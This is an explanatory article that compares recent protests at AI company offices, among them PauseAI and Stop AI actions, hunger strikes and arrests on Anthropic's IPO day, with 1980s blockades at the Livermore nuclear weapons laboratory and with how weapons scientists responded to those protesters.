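# Protests at nuclear weapons and biomedical research laboratories as precedents for AI lab protests

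## What are AI lab protests, and why compare them with earlier laboratory protests?

An AI lab protest is a demonstration, blockade or hunger strike at the offices of a company that develops frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Activists have held them since 2023, mainly in San Francisco and London and mainly against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most protesters fear that these companies will build AI more capable than humans and lose control of it, and that this could at worst lead to human extinction. Others object to military uses of AI, surveillance, job losses or the water that data centres consume.

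The AI lab protest movement is three and a half years old, which is a short time in which to judge it. Opponents of nuclear weapons and animal experiments protested at laboratories decades ago, so it is now possible to see what happened to those laboratories, the people who worked there and the laws that govern the work. Those campaigns are the closest precedent that AI protesters and AI companies have, but how close is debatable. An AI company is not a government weapons laboratory, and few people object to training a language model for the reasons that others object to experiments on monkeys.

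### Who protests, and what they want

People who worried about AI risk used to work mostly behind the scenes, taking safety research jobs at AI companies or posts in government and trying to steer events from there. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this an "inside game". Street protest is the newer approach, and the groups that use it disagree about how far to go.

PauseAI is the largest network. According to its *About Us* page, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 after putting his job on hold. It now has national chapters on several continents. PauseAI wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems until they can be proven safe and kept under democratic control. Its code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law.

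Stop AI came out of a dispute within PauseAI over breaking the law. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to do so openly, but PauseAI's leaders would not allow it, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI in the United States, told Fortune (2026). Stop AI also asks for more than PauseAI does. According to Morgan (2026), it seeks a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks) and on anything beyond it, and its members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut.

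Looser coalitions have formed around these two groups. Stop the AI Race organises marches in San Francisco and asks chief executives to commit publicly to a conditional pause. One of its organisers, the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, argues that a pause becomes enforceable once every company has agreed to it. In Britain, Pull the Plug wants ordinary people to have a say in how AI enters their lives. Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched in August 2026, wants Congress to legislate. Its founders learned to organise in other movements, and they talk about other issues as well as extinction.

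### How the protests grew

PauseAI counts a picket outside Microsoft's Brussels lobbying office on 23 May 2023 as its first public action, although its own list of protests also includes Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco a few days earlier. These protests were small. In February 2024 dozens of people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters, and that May PauseAI coordinated protests in thirteen countries ahead of an intergovernmental AI summit in Seoul. In February 2025 police made the first notable arrests, of three Stop AI members who had blocked OpenAI's doors. In June 2025 PauseAI held its largest protest up to then, at Google DeepMind's London office, and accused the company of breaking its safety commitments.

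On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter, who had left Stop AI the month before, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Days later Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after a fainting episode. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days. Several news outlets covered the strikes, and neither company responded.

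AI lab protests grew unevenly in 2026. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated that a London march from OpenAI's office peaked at about 300 people. In March, Stop the AI Race marched past Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, put the gathering at Anthropic in the dozens, while Trazzi, whom Futurism cited, called the event the biggest AI safety protest in US history. Both may well be right, given how small these protests had been. By 11 July, hundreds were marching in San Francisco, according to Hunter (2026) in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that "Freeze AI Now", the walkout that Irreplaceable called for 20 October, reached 50 cities and college campuses but brought only about two dozen people to OpenAI.

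Anthropic then held its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public and the largest such sale ever. In its filing for the offering, the company had said that its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successor. On 19 November, the day trading began, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters. Pho (2026), who was at the scene, reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that police arrested at least four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors.

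Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike at the same address. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reported that Callender wants Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and print a warning on its products titled "AI might kill everyone". Callender set eight conditions in all, and meeting any one of them would end the fast, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). The strike was in its tenth day on 2 December, when Pho (2026) described it in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

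### The two older families of protest

The first family is the campaign against nuclear weapons laboratories. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in a small city east of San Francisco, is one of the two places where the United States designs its nuclear warheads. In the early 1980s thousands of people protested at its gates, and many sat down in the road expecting to go to jail. Around 1969, students had pressed the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford University to stop doing military research or to give up the laboratories that did it. Most of these protesters feared nuclear war. Some, especially the religious ones, also believed that building nuclear weapons is wrong even if no one ever uses them. They opposed a largely secret government programme whose scientists often believed that their work kept the peace.

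The second family is the campaign against animal experiments, which grew in the United States and Britain from the 1970s. Its tactics were more varied. Some activists worked undercover in laboratories and took photographs. Others picketed universities and testing companies, demonstrated at researchers' homes, or pressured the banks and suppliers that laboratories depended on. A small minority broke in, set fires or planted bombs. Most of the campaigners objected to the experiments themselves, however safely and competently a laboratory carried them out. Their targets included universities and private firms, and the firms needed investors and lenders, much as AI companies do.

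### Why protest at a workplace?

Although a company cannot ban a technology as a parliament can, protesters who go to a laboratory hope to have influence in one or more of three ways.

One way protesters can influence a lab is through its employees. They can resign, refuse particular projects or argue with their managers, and trouble hiring scarce specialists is a serious problem for a company. The February 2024 protest at OpenAI took place in the evening, as staff were leaving, and the organisers pleaded with engineers to quit, VentureBeat reported. Reichstadter addressed his hunger strike to Anthropic's "management, directors and employees". Raemon (2026) makes the most developed version of this appeal in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong. Raemon grants that Anthropic's staff work hard on safety and feel that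 outside critics overgeneralise about them. But Raemon thinks the company's strategy is probably unworkable however hard they try, and that employees therefore need a very strong reason to keep doing their jobs when they could spend the time arguing with their leaders or with politicians.

Employees who pass a protest on their way to lunch may not be open to its message. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a 2026 protest over military AI outside OpenAI, where a few people, apparently employees, walked in and out while "studiously avoiding eye contact". People who do this may be unmoved, embarrassed or privately having doubts, and onlookers can't tell which. Pressure from protesters can also make colleagues unite against them.

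Protesters can also put pressure on a lab through the news. Very few people will see a picket on Howard Street, but a headquarters gives photographers a backdrop and reporters a named opponent, and a company that sells to the public has a reputation to lose. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes Callender as saying, "It would be bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days". A hunger strike is hard on the person fasting, but one person can get coverage that a march of several hundred might not.

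The last route is through those who fund or regulate the work. PauseAI picketed Microsoft in 2023 because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but the group addressed its demand to governments, and to the European Union in particular. PauseAI (2023) argued in its press release that companies would not give up a competitive position voluntarily, so governments would have to impose a pause. Other protesters targeted funding directly on the day of Anthropic's share offering. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* that they tried to block the door of the Nasdaq building in New York, where a group named Stop Funding Billionaires warned that index funds would expose working people's retirement savings to losses.

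The routes can work against each other. A blockade that gets on the evening news may also annoy an engineer it kept out of the building, who might have been the most likely person to speak up inside the lab.

### Terms for tactics

Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent lawbreaking by people who accept arrest. The blockade of Anthropic's doors fits this definition, but a hunger strike on a public pavement normally does not, because it breaks no law. The definition also excludes violence, such as when a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's house in April 2026 (Nolan, 2026).

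Activists often use the two terms together, but direct action means action, lawful or not, that is meant to obstruct the work itself rather than ask someone else to stop it. Freeing animals from a laboratory is direct action in the full sense, because the experiment cannot continue without them. Blocking the lobby of an AI company is a weaker case. A model keeps training even if its engineers cannot enter the building, so the blockade works mainly as a message.

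A secondary target is a supplier, insurer, lender or builder that protesters press to stop dealing with the laboratory. Protesters reason that such a firm has little at stake in the research, so it will give up a troublesome client more readily than the laboratory will stop its work.

The radical flank effect occurs when a more extreme group changes support for a moderate group in the same movement. The extreme group may make the moderates look reasonable, so that officials who would once have ignored them now want to talk, or it may discredit the whole movement. PauseAI's American branch has stated publicly that it "does not work with StopAI", as one would expect of a group that fears being discredited by association.

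### Did the protest cause the change?

It is often hard to tell whether a policy that changed after a protest changed because of it. The Brussels picket is an example. In May 2023 PauseAI asked governments to hold a summit on the dangers of AI, and in November the British government held one at Bletchley Park. But by the time of the picket, more than 27,000 people had already signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the pioneering AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn of the risks. Within weeks of the picket, the heads of the leading AI companies had compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The small picket probably deserves little credit for the summit, though it would be hard to prove that it contributed nothing.

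The same alarm can produce both the protest and the policy. Timing also misleads because experienced activists choose targets that already look ready to give way, so a concession that follows a protest might have happened anyway. Testimony from those involved needs care, since campaigners have reason to claim a victory and officials have reason to deny that protesters influenced them. It is just as hard to tell whether a protest influenced an individual's decision. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", was among the protesters on 19 November. He resigned two months after the July march to the company's offices, but that sequence alone is no reason to think the march influenced him.

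Several kinds of better evidence exist for some of the older campaigns. One is a comparison between a laboratory, university or country that faced protest and a similar one that did not. If both changed course at about the same time, protest probably was not the reason. Similar pairs are hard to find because protesters do not choose their targets at random.

Insiders' testimony can show whether decision-makers had the protesters in mind. Minutes and letters from the time are better evidence than memoirs, because memoirists know how things turned out. Testimony is often the only evidence of how protests affected employees, and it tends to come from those who left or felt strongly enough to talk.

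Surveys measure opinion among the public or the staff, and are most useful when they ask the same question before and after a protest. Even then, other events in the same weeks could explain a shift. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning some participants to read an account of a protest and others to read a different text, then comparing their views. If the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from what they read. But a participant who reads one article for a few minutes is in a very different position from a scientist who walks past the same picket line every morning for a year, or a minister who has to settle a budget.

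## What happened at the gates of the Livermore weapons laboratory?

The physicist Edward Teller helped set up Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 1952 as a rival to the older weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. By 1982, Livermore had produced warheads for the Polaris, Poseidon and Minuteman missiles, and its scientists were working on laser and particle-beam weapons for use in space (*Why arms protesters in US turn to civil disobedience*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1982).

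Protesters went there to "Stop the Bomb Where It Starts", the slogan on their T-shirts. Another reason was the several hundred pounds of plutonium kept on the site, which critics thought dangerous in an earthquake-prone area. The University of California ran the laboratory under a federal contract, so protesters could also appeal to the university's president and regents, who were easier to argue with than the Pentagon.

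### The labs conversion campaign

The blockades that made Livermore famous followed five years of quieter work. In 1976 a few experienced antiwar organisers founded the University of California Nuclear Weapons Labs Conversion Project, which wanted Livermore and Los Alamos to switch from weapons to peaceful research. In Science for the People's *Challenging the Weapons Labs* (1981), members explained that they chose the laboratories because the nuclear arms business usually seems "out of sight and far away", and a laboratory gave people nearby some connection to it.

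Much of the group's work was research. Its members went to almost every meeting of the committee that the university had set up to review its ties to the laboratories, read everything the committee released, and answered its report with one of their own. In the spring of 1979 they helped to stage a public hearing at which experts discussed earthquakes and plutonium leaks, and they brought about 4,000 people to a rally at the laboratory in a rainstorm. In the week before the rally, two Japanese Buddhists fasted, prayed and drummed at the visitors' centre from sunrise to sunset, with pictures of the bombed cities in front of them. By the members' account, the head of security told a leafleter that the two men had mirrors and were trying to knock out the laboratory's surveillance camera.

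The project also got inside the building. When the laboratory refused to let it put literature in the visitors' centre, its members sued with help from the American Civil Liberties Union and won. The lawsuit also gained them use of the auditorium, provided that an employee requested it. An employee did, and one evening in 1980 the economist Seymour Melman and Rear Admiral Gene LaRocque, both critics of the arms race, spoke there. This was probably the closest that protesters at Livermore came to a conversation with the people who worked there.

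By 1981 the members openly admitted that they had achieved none of their stated goals. The Reagan administration was expanding weapons work at both laboratories, and several of the most active members had left to look after their families or had tired of the issue. The members did think they had made nuclear weapons a subject of local argument, but they also suspected that having to answer them had made the laboratories better at public relations.

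### How a blockade worked

Activists founded the Livermore Action Group in Berkeley in October 1981. *Finding aid to the Livermore Action Group records* (Ets-Hokin, 2022) lists the group's aims as nuclear disarmament, a less militarised American society and a fairer distribution of wealth. The group used mass civil disobedience. Leonard Post, a lawyer who advised the blockaders, told The Christian Science Monitor that they had already tried petitions, referendums and letters to Congress, and that the government would take notice only when people went to jail.

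The group first blockaded the laboratory on 1 February 1982. Nearly 750 people arrived by dawn and sat down at the entrances, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ellsberg, others arrested in protest at A-arms lab* (1982). The laboratory's security force arrested more than 100 of them, including Daniel Ellsberg, the former government adviser who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Smaller blockades followed that spring.

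The basic unit was the affinity group, a small circle of people who shared a faith, a neighbourhood or just a friendship and looked after one another during a protest. Each affinity group sent a "spoke" to a council that made the main decisions about an action. The council worked by consensus, meaning people talked until nobody was prepared to block the proposal.

The historian Barbara Epstein joined the group and went to jail with about a thousand other people for blocking the laboratory's road, according to University of California Press, which published her study of the movement in 1991. In a 2001 essay in Monthly Review, she traced the affinity group to Spanish anarchists, consensus decision-making to the Quakers and large-scale civil disobedience to the civil rights movement.

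Newcomers trained before they joined a blockade. *Chapter I (May-December 1982)* of *Direct Action*, a novel that the group's staff member George Franklin Hawkins wrote under the name Luke Hauser, describes a day of training in a Quaker meeting hall. In it, twenty people who had never been arrested at a protest act out talking to laboratory workers, dealing with the police and reaching a decision under pressure. The book is fiction, but Hawkins had the group's files to work from.

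*Blockading the Bombmakers* (Stallone, 1982) is an eyewitness account of the blockade on 21 June 1982, written for the newspaper of the Abalone Alliance, a Californian network against nuclear power. Protesters had blocked every entrance before first light, and by 5:30 a.m. police were making arrests while laboratory workers' cars stood in the road. As soon as officers cleared one line of blockaders, another formed further along. The officers then had to walk over to it, announce the offence, and photograph, handcuff and lead away each person separately. Supporters who did not want to go to jail, known as "minglers", joined each line and stepped off the road when the police moved in.

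Stallone counted 1,332 arrests by 1:30 p.m., out of about 4,000 protesters, and 89 more arrests the next day. Ets-Hokin gives 1,360 arrests and 7,000 demonstrators over the two days.

### How much work did the blockades stop?

As far as anyone can tell, the June 1982 protest disrupted the laboratory very little. The sheriff's office said that police had made more than 1,000 of the arrests by 9 a.m., so most of the obstruction was probably over early in the working day. Jack Kahn, an associate director of the laboratory, put Monday's security bill at between $500,000 and $1 million. Stallone pointed out that the laboratory spent roughly that much on developing nuclear weapons every working day. With about 250 working days in a year, the bill came to about 0.4% of annual spending on weapons development.

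The next year's blockade was no more of an obstacle. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stiff penalties force review of antinuclear strategy* (1983) called it "more a distraction than an impediment", and the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, said it had little effect on the work. Batzel had an interest in saying so, but the protesters themselves talked mostly about making people think.

Protests at other military sites in California suggest that this was a limit of the tactic and had little to do with Livermore. In March 1983 protesters walked onto Vandenberg Air Force Base, which tests missiles, and one group kept workers out of the missile assembly building for nearly half an hour, according to FoundSF's *The Second Vandenberg Air Force Base Blockade, March 1983*. That July, protesters arrived at dawn to blockade the Concord Naval Weapons Station and found hardly any traffic to stop. The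 navy had heard about the plan and bussed its workers in an hour early, according to the issue of the Abalone Alliance's newspaper that opened with *Wartime for Bonzo?* (1983). The protesters came back unannounced the next morning and held up traffic at some entrances for as long as an hour.

### Jail

The blockaders had more leverage in jail than they had blocking the road, because a county can hold and try a few dozen people, but jury trials for a thousand are a serious expense. In 1982 the authorities held the men in the county jail and the women in a disused army camp. They then reduced the charges to jaywalking to avoid the cost of jury trials, and everyone was free within three days.

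The court was tougher after the blockade of June 1983. A municipal judge imposed fines of up to $250 and two years of probation, during which anyone who joined another demonstration would go to jail. Probation could have ended the group, since its main activity was getting arrested at demonstrations. About 600 people refused to go before the judge and stayed in custody. After more than a week, with bad publicity growing, the district attorney offered them a choice of five more days in jail or a $150 fine. The county said that holding and processing the protesters had cost it over $1 million, and the laboratory reported spending a similar sum on security.

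*Livermore, thirty years on* (Waging Nonviolence, 2012) is a participant's account of the stand-off. Most of the prisoners spent two weeks in tents on the jail's grounds rather than accept probation, and the authorities eventually dropped the demand for it. Ellsberg, one of the prisoners, gave workshops on national security. At a 3 a.m. hearing, one young man told the court that he had joined the blockade as a lark because his friends were going. After two weeks with Ellsberg, he said, "thanks to you, judge, now I'm an anti-nuclear activist!"

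This account comes from someone who stayed in the movement and told it long afterwards, so it may not be fully reliable. But it suggests an effect of the protests that a count of delayed cars would miss. Mass jailing put hundreds of sympathetic people together, at the county's expense, with little to do except talk about nuclear weapons.

### Why the group declined

The June 1983 blockade was smaller than the one before. In *Livermore Action Group Adopts New Strategy, Fall 1983*, Barbara Haber, a member who helped write the strategy, put the drop in participation at 20%. That would fit the 1,100 arrests that the Waging Nonviolence writer remembered, while the Christian Science Monitor's figure of about 900 would mean a larger drop.

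Epstein thinks participation was bound to fall. In each campaign of this kind, she argued in Monthly Review, the protests stopped growing once everyone willing to go to jail over the issue had joined. It then became obvious that civil disobedience alone would not end the arms race, and the movement struggled to think of anything else to do. Two blockades are weak evidence that participation had reached a limit, but the timing supports her argument. The judge set the harsh probation terms after the 1983 arrests, so fear of them cannot explain why fewer people came that June, though it may well have kept people away afterwards.

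Haber had seen the same problem from inside the group, early enough to act on it. The members were mostly white and middle class, and after two and a half years the group had stopped growing. Thirty or forty people did much of the organising for a network of more than 2,000. People with jobs and families could not easily spend a week in jail, and Haber worried that the group treated those who could as heroes and everyone else as less committed. The editors of the Abalone Alliance's newspaper had asked that summer whether civil disobedience was "a luxury that only a few can afford".

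So in September 1983 the group adopted a plan to put more effort into legal demonstrations, community organising and education, while keeping civil disobedience central. Even this modest change took a full day of debate at the group's congress, a month's delay and another long day at a regional council. Some members feared that the group would lose its nerve. Haber thought they were more deeply afraid of losing a community that many had come to love, and she warned that group life could become an end in itself.

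Epstein puts much of the blame on the movement's insistence on consensus, even when it was slow, and its reluctance to admit that it had leaders. She argued that without open leadership, members could not hold their leaders to account or bring on replacements when they wore out. Haber's remedy was to spread the organising among many more people. The two diagnoses are fairly compatible, since a group can both lack recognised leaders and leave most of the work to forty people.

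The group held no large blockade at Livermore in 1984 because organisers feared it would be a smaller repeat of earlier ones, according to Ets-Hokin. Some protest continued, and that April police arrested 37 people at the laboratory and half a dozen more at its remote test site, as The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984) reported. The group dissolved in 1985 despite the new plan.

Epstein also says that the easing of the arms race ended these campaigns. That explanation fits Livermore less well, because the group there was gone two years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed their 1987 treaty to scrap a whole class of missiles.

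The wider movement still had people willing to accept arrest. In June 1986 police made a record 149 arrests at the Nevada Test Site, where the government tested nuclear weapons underground, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Record 149 Arrested in Nevada Nuclear Protest*. Protest there was therefore growing after the Livermore group had disbanded. The Nevada record was still only about a ninth of the June 1982 total at Livermore, which had the advantage of being a short drive from Berkeley and San Francisco.

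### The annual vigils

Smaller groups kept returning to Livermore on Good Friday and on 6 August, the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing. The Nuclear Resister, a newsletter that records antinuclear arrests, described a Good Friday service in 2001 as the twentieth, so the first was held at about the time of the early blockades. Police arrested 62 of the 150 people at the 2001 service. In 2013 they arrested 37 out of about 100 (Thomas, 2013, *37 arrested at Livermore Lab Good Friday protest*). In 2014 there were 40 arrests among 115 people (Thomas, 2014, *Livermore lab security arrests 40 in annual Good Friday anti-nuke protest*). By 2019 the numbers had fallen to 23 arrests among about 70 people (Ecumenical Peace Institute and Livermore Conversion Project, 2019, *Twenty-three arrests at Good Friday blockade of Livermore Nuclear Weapons Lab*).

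Protests at the Livermore gates follow a routine that both sides know. After prayers and speeches, the crowd walks to a gate, and some people sit or lie down in the road. The police order them to leave, arrest those who stay, and release them with a citation. After one Hiroshima Day protest, officers drove 37 people a few blocks away and released them with trespass citations that nobody expected to lead to prosecution, according to The Nuclear Resister. The laboratory's spokesman said of the 2013 blockade, "From every perspective, it went well," which suggests that the laboratory did not see it as a threat to its work.

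The vigils continue. About 100 people came on 6 August 2025, and police cited nine, according to *Nine people block entrance to Livermore Lab* (Kelley and Yundt, 2025). A year later, protesters joined hands across the road and blocked it for about 30 minutes, and police cited thirteen (Tri-Valley CAREs, *Activists gather at Livermore Lab to demand nuclear abolition*, 2026). Meanwhile the laboratory has prospered, with a 2025 budget request that Kelley and Yundt put at nearly $3 billion, 89.5% of it for nuclear weapons.

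Scott Yundt directs Tri-Valley CAREs, a local group that monitors the laboratory year-round. At the Good Friday service in 2026, he credited decades of protest around the country with helping to cut nuclear stockpiles by 80% since 1986 and with stopping two planned American weapons, as Bechtel reported in *On Good Friday, protesters at Livermore Lab urge an end to nuclear weapons* (2026). Yundt is a campaigner and was speaking to supporters, and the end of the cold war is an obvious alternative explanation for most of that reduction. His claims that protest stopped nuclear waste incinerators and high-explosive tests near Livermore are easier to believe, since local opposition often decides whether such projects go ahead.

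The vigils continue partly because many of the people who come are there to pray or to mourn, and would come whether or not the vigils slowed the laboratory down or affected policy. Marylia Kelley of Tri-Valley CAREs spoke in 2025 of a duty to take over from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who are dying out.

The vigils also help the campaign during the rest of the year. At the 2026 service, Yundt asked people to attend public hearings on new plutonium bomb cores and to press their representatives about a disarmament resolution. The organizers also still use the methods of the 1980s. The planners of that August's protest had "reaffirmed by consensus" their guidelines for the day, according to its flyer, Tri-Valley CAREs' *Nuclear Abolition or Extinction?* (2026). But arrested protesters are now cited and quickly released, so they no longer spend two weeks in a tent holding workshops,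 which may have been the blockades' best way of turning casual participants into activists.

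## How did weapons scientists react to the protesters?

Most of the evidence on how Livermore's employees reacted to the protests comes from Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist and former antinuclear activist who lived in the community to research his ethnography, *Nuclear Rites*. He found that most of the weapons scientists he met were comfortable with their work, and that the blockades did little to weaken their reasons for feeling that way. Other sources describe a few people who quit, but nobody seems to have counted them.

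### An activist moves to Livermore

As an activist in San Francisco in the 1980s, Gusterson feared for years that he would die in a nuclear war. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* (1996) reports that his views began to soften when he debated a Livermore scientist at a local high school. Gusterson was struck by how much he liked the man, according to *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of the book in MIT Technology Review. In 1987, three years after the debate, he moved to Livermore to study scientists like the one he had debated.

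Gusterson had no security clearance, so he couldn't watch the scientists work, and the cafeteria was the only part of the laboratory open to him. In *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, a talk he gave years later, he said he knew one person in town, whose father was a weapons scientist. The father spent three hours telling Gusterson his life story and then gave him the names of five colleagues, who suggested others, until dozens had agreed to talk. Gusterson also shared houses with laboratory employees, went to church with them, ran up a bar tab, and joined a baseball team and a basketball team in the laboratory's sports league.

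This brought him much closer to the scientists than the protesters at the gate got, but it probably affected what he heard. A researcher who finds people through their friends tends to meet sociable, settled people. Someone with serious doubts, whose job depended on a clearance, had good reason not to talk to a former activist. Gusterson also arrived four years after the last of the big blockades, so people described that period to him from memory. He did let his subjects respond, and the book ends with fourteen pages of comments by nine of them, including laboratory workers, church leaders and activists (Yee 1998, in a review also titled *Nuclear Rites*).

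### Who the scientists were

More of the weapons scientists Gusterson met were liberals than conservatives, though he had expected right-wing Republicans. Some had protested against the Vietnam War or worked in the civil rights movement. About 70% of those he interviewed were active Christians, mostly Catholics and members of the older Protestant churches. According to University of California Press's summary of *Nuclear Rites* (1996), Gusterson concludes that scientists and protesters were "alike in surprising ways" and shared the worries of an increasingly insecure middle class.

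Few of the scientists told Gusterson that they had set out to design nuclear weapons. They talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork, the lasers and the supercomputers. Many had not wanted a university career, with its low pay and endless grant applications, or a job in industry, where they would have had less freedom. A professor who had taught several of them told him that his kinder, gentler students went to the weapons laboratories, while the cut-throat ones became professors.

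When Gusterson asked weapons scientists about ethics, they cited deterrence, the theory that a country will not start a war if it expects ruinous retaliation. They told him that their weapons would never be used and that they had no nightmares about nuclear war. Some thought their work more ethical than designing napalm or land mines, because they saw nuclear warheads as a way to prevent war rather than to maim and kill people. One man was proud of helping to save millions of lives by preventing a third world war. The essay *At Peace With The Bomb*, by someone who spent a career in the nuclear weapons establishment without designing weapons, also says that most staff at the laboratories considered deterrence a sufficient justification for their careers. It mentions the high pay, job security and generous pensions as well.

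Fear of nuclear weapons could lead a person to work at the laboratory as well as to protest against it, as one of Gusterson's interviewees shows. McMaster University's *Writing Problems*, a set of teaching materials, retells the story of "Sylvia", a Japanese-American physicist and the only non-white member of the warhead design group. Her aunt had witnessed the bombing of Hiroshima and suffered radiation sickness. Sylvia said that she had joined the laboratory partly because she was afraid of big weapons and wanted to see for herself what was going on. She opposed a halt to nuclear testing because she wanted the weapons to be as predictable as possible.

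### How recruits became comfortable with the work

Gusterson thinks people acquired some of these beliefs after arriving at Livermore. In a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation in New Mexico, he wrote that the laboratory "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements" as it turns newcomers into weapons scientists.

The process began with the "Q" clearance, which gave access to nuclear secrets. Yee reports that Gusterson treats getting one as a rite of passage. Being checked and accepted made people proud of their skill and patriotism, but it also led them to avoid anything that might look suspicious. MIT Technology Review gives the example of going to a peace group's meeting. They couldn't discuss their work at home, and one scientist's wife learned what his project was only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson.

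Secrecy therefore kept some of the people most likely to question scientists from doing so. A spouse who didn't know what a project was, for example, could hardly object to it. Both the publisher and MIT News mention dark humour as part of life at Livermore, and it presumably helped people to live with what they couldn't discuss more seriously.

Nuclear testing was the most important part of becoming a weapons scientist. Gusterson's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* (Institute for Advanced Study) explains that Livermore's main product was tests, since other sites manufactured the weapons once a series of tests had settled the design. Younger designers learned the craft by working on tests, and senior designers judged them by their performance. A successful test required solving formidable technical problems, and scientists who had done this became more confident that competent handling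 could keep nuclear weapons under control. Gusterson argues that they then extended this confidence to deterrence, although a successful test is poor evidence that governments will behave sensibly in a crisis.

Through their work, scientists also learned to talk about explosions in a way that left out the victims. Most of those Gusterson interviewed mentioned only in passing what their bombs could do to people. He wrote that their technical language described a human body as a set of components interacting with blast waves and flying glass. He compared three men who had seen bombs explode above ground. One called the explosion "a very spectacular result". The second found it stunning but had a heavy feeling afterwards and lasting misgivings about his work. The third crouched in terror, wet himself, and eventually stopped working on nuclear weapons.

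Three cases are weak evidence, but the comparison suggests why argument had so little effect on the men's younger colleagues. Once testing moved underground, new designers no longer felt the heat and blast of the explosions. Protesters tried to convey that experience with photographs of Hiroshima. Doctors in the peace movement described in detail what a typical bomb would do to a city's people, and MIT Technology Review credits them with shifting the public debate away from technical abstractions. But the weapons scientists already knew the figures and had spent years learning to think about them calmly.

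### How the laboratory absorbed the protests

On the day of the largest blockade, in June 1982, laboratory associate director Jack Kahn told The Christian Science Monitor that employees and protesters had similar goals but a "significantly different" approach. He said employees believed that peace required talking "from a point of strength".

Judging by what Gusterson heard five years later, many scientists sincerely held this view, and it was also a very effective defence. A protester who says that building nuclear weapons is wrong is asking the scientist to justify a career. But if both want peace, the question becomes how best to get it, which depends on facts about Soviet intentions, warheads and military strategy. The scientist knows more about at least some of these, and much of the information is secret, so the scientist can easily see the protester as well-meaning but ignorant of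 the subject.

The clearest example of that attitude comes from the Texas Panhandle, home of the Pantex plant, which assembles American nuclear weapons. *Cold War Anxieties, Patriotism, and Religious Antinuclearism in the Texas Panhandle*, a scholarly article that draws on interviews there, reports local hostility to outsiders who "didn't know what they were talking about". Farmers who lived beside the plant and opposed its expansion faced the same accusation. At Livermore, scientists may also have found the protesters too emotional. Gusterson thought that weapons scientists had to suppress a feeling of physical vulnerability and that activists had to embrace it, so behaviour that seemed honest to one group could easily seem hysterical to the other. MIT Technology Review's reviewer, who had interviewed many activists for his own book, thought this was unfair to them. They had told him that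 they could accept their own deaths and were driven by the threat to the world they would leave behind.

Managers treated a blockade mainly as a traffic and safety problem. On 1 October 1996 one laboratory, named only as "the Laboratory" in its notice, warned staff that protesters might block the road the next day. In *Use common sense when dealing with protesters* (1996), Bill Sprouse of its Special Projects Office acknowledged that the First Amendment protected protest. But he told employees not to remove a roadblock themselves or get into a confrontation, which protesters sometimes wanted if reporters were present. He advised them to "sit tight and let the police handle the situation".

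That was sensible advice, since an angry driver could hurt someone sitting in the road. The notice neither forbade nor encouraged employees to talk to protesters. An employee who followed it would wait in the car until the police had cleared the road, and then go to work.

Some protesters at the Nevada Test Site, where both weapons laboratories tested their designs, tried to be friendlier. In the mid-1980s Julia Occhiogrosso joined a Lenten vigil there with the Nevada Desert Experience, a religious group. In *Interview with Julia Occhiogrosso* (2004), she recalled standing beside the road each morning to wave at workers on their way to the site. Her group did not regard the workers as evildoers, because it thought that everyone shared responsibility for the arms race through the way they lived. The workers are unlikely to have felt threatened, but waving as they passed involved very little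 contact with them. Occhiogrosso thought that nobody could measure what the protests at the site had led to, though she was certain that some of the people who came had gone home and made a difference in their own communities.

Not every scientist at Livermore stayed calm. MIT News reported that some "suffered greatly", especially Christians who found the laboratory under attack from local churches in the 1980s. Yee's review says that churches in Livermore itself took a very different position from their national organisations, so the attacks may have come mostly from elsewhere in the region. National church leaders were outspoken. Time's *Nuclear pacifists question the "just war" theory* reported that the regional executives of the American Baptist Churches had called the existence of nuclear weapons an affront to Christian belief. A scientist must have found it harder to dismiss the leaders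 of a church he attended every week than to dismiss a stranger in the road as ignorant.

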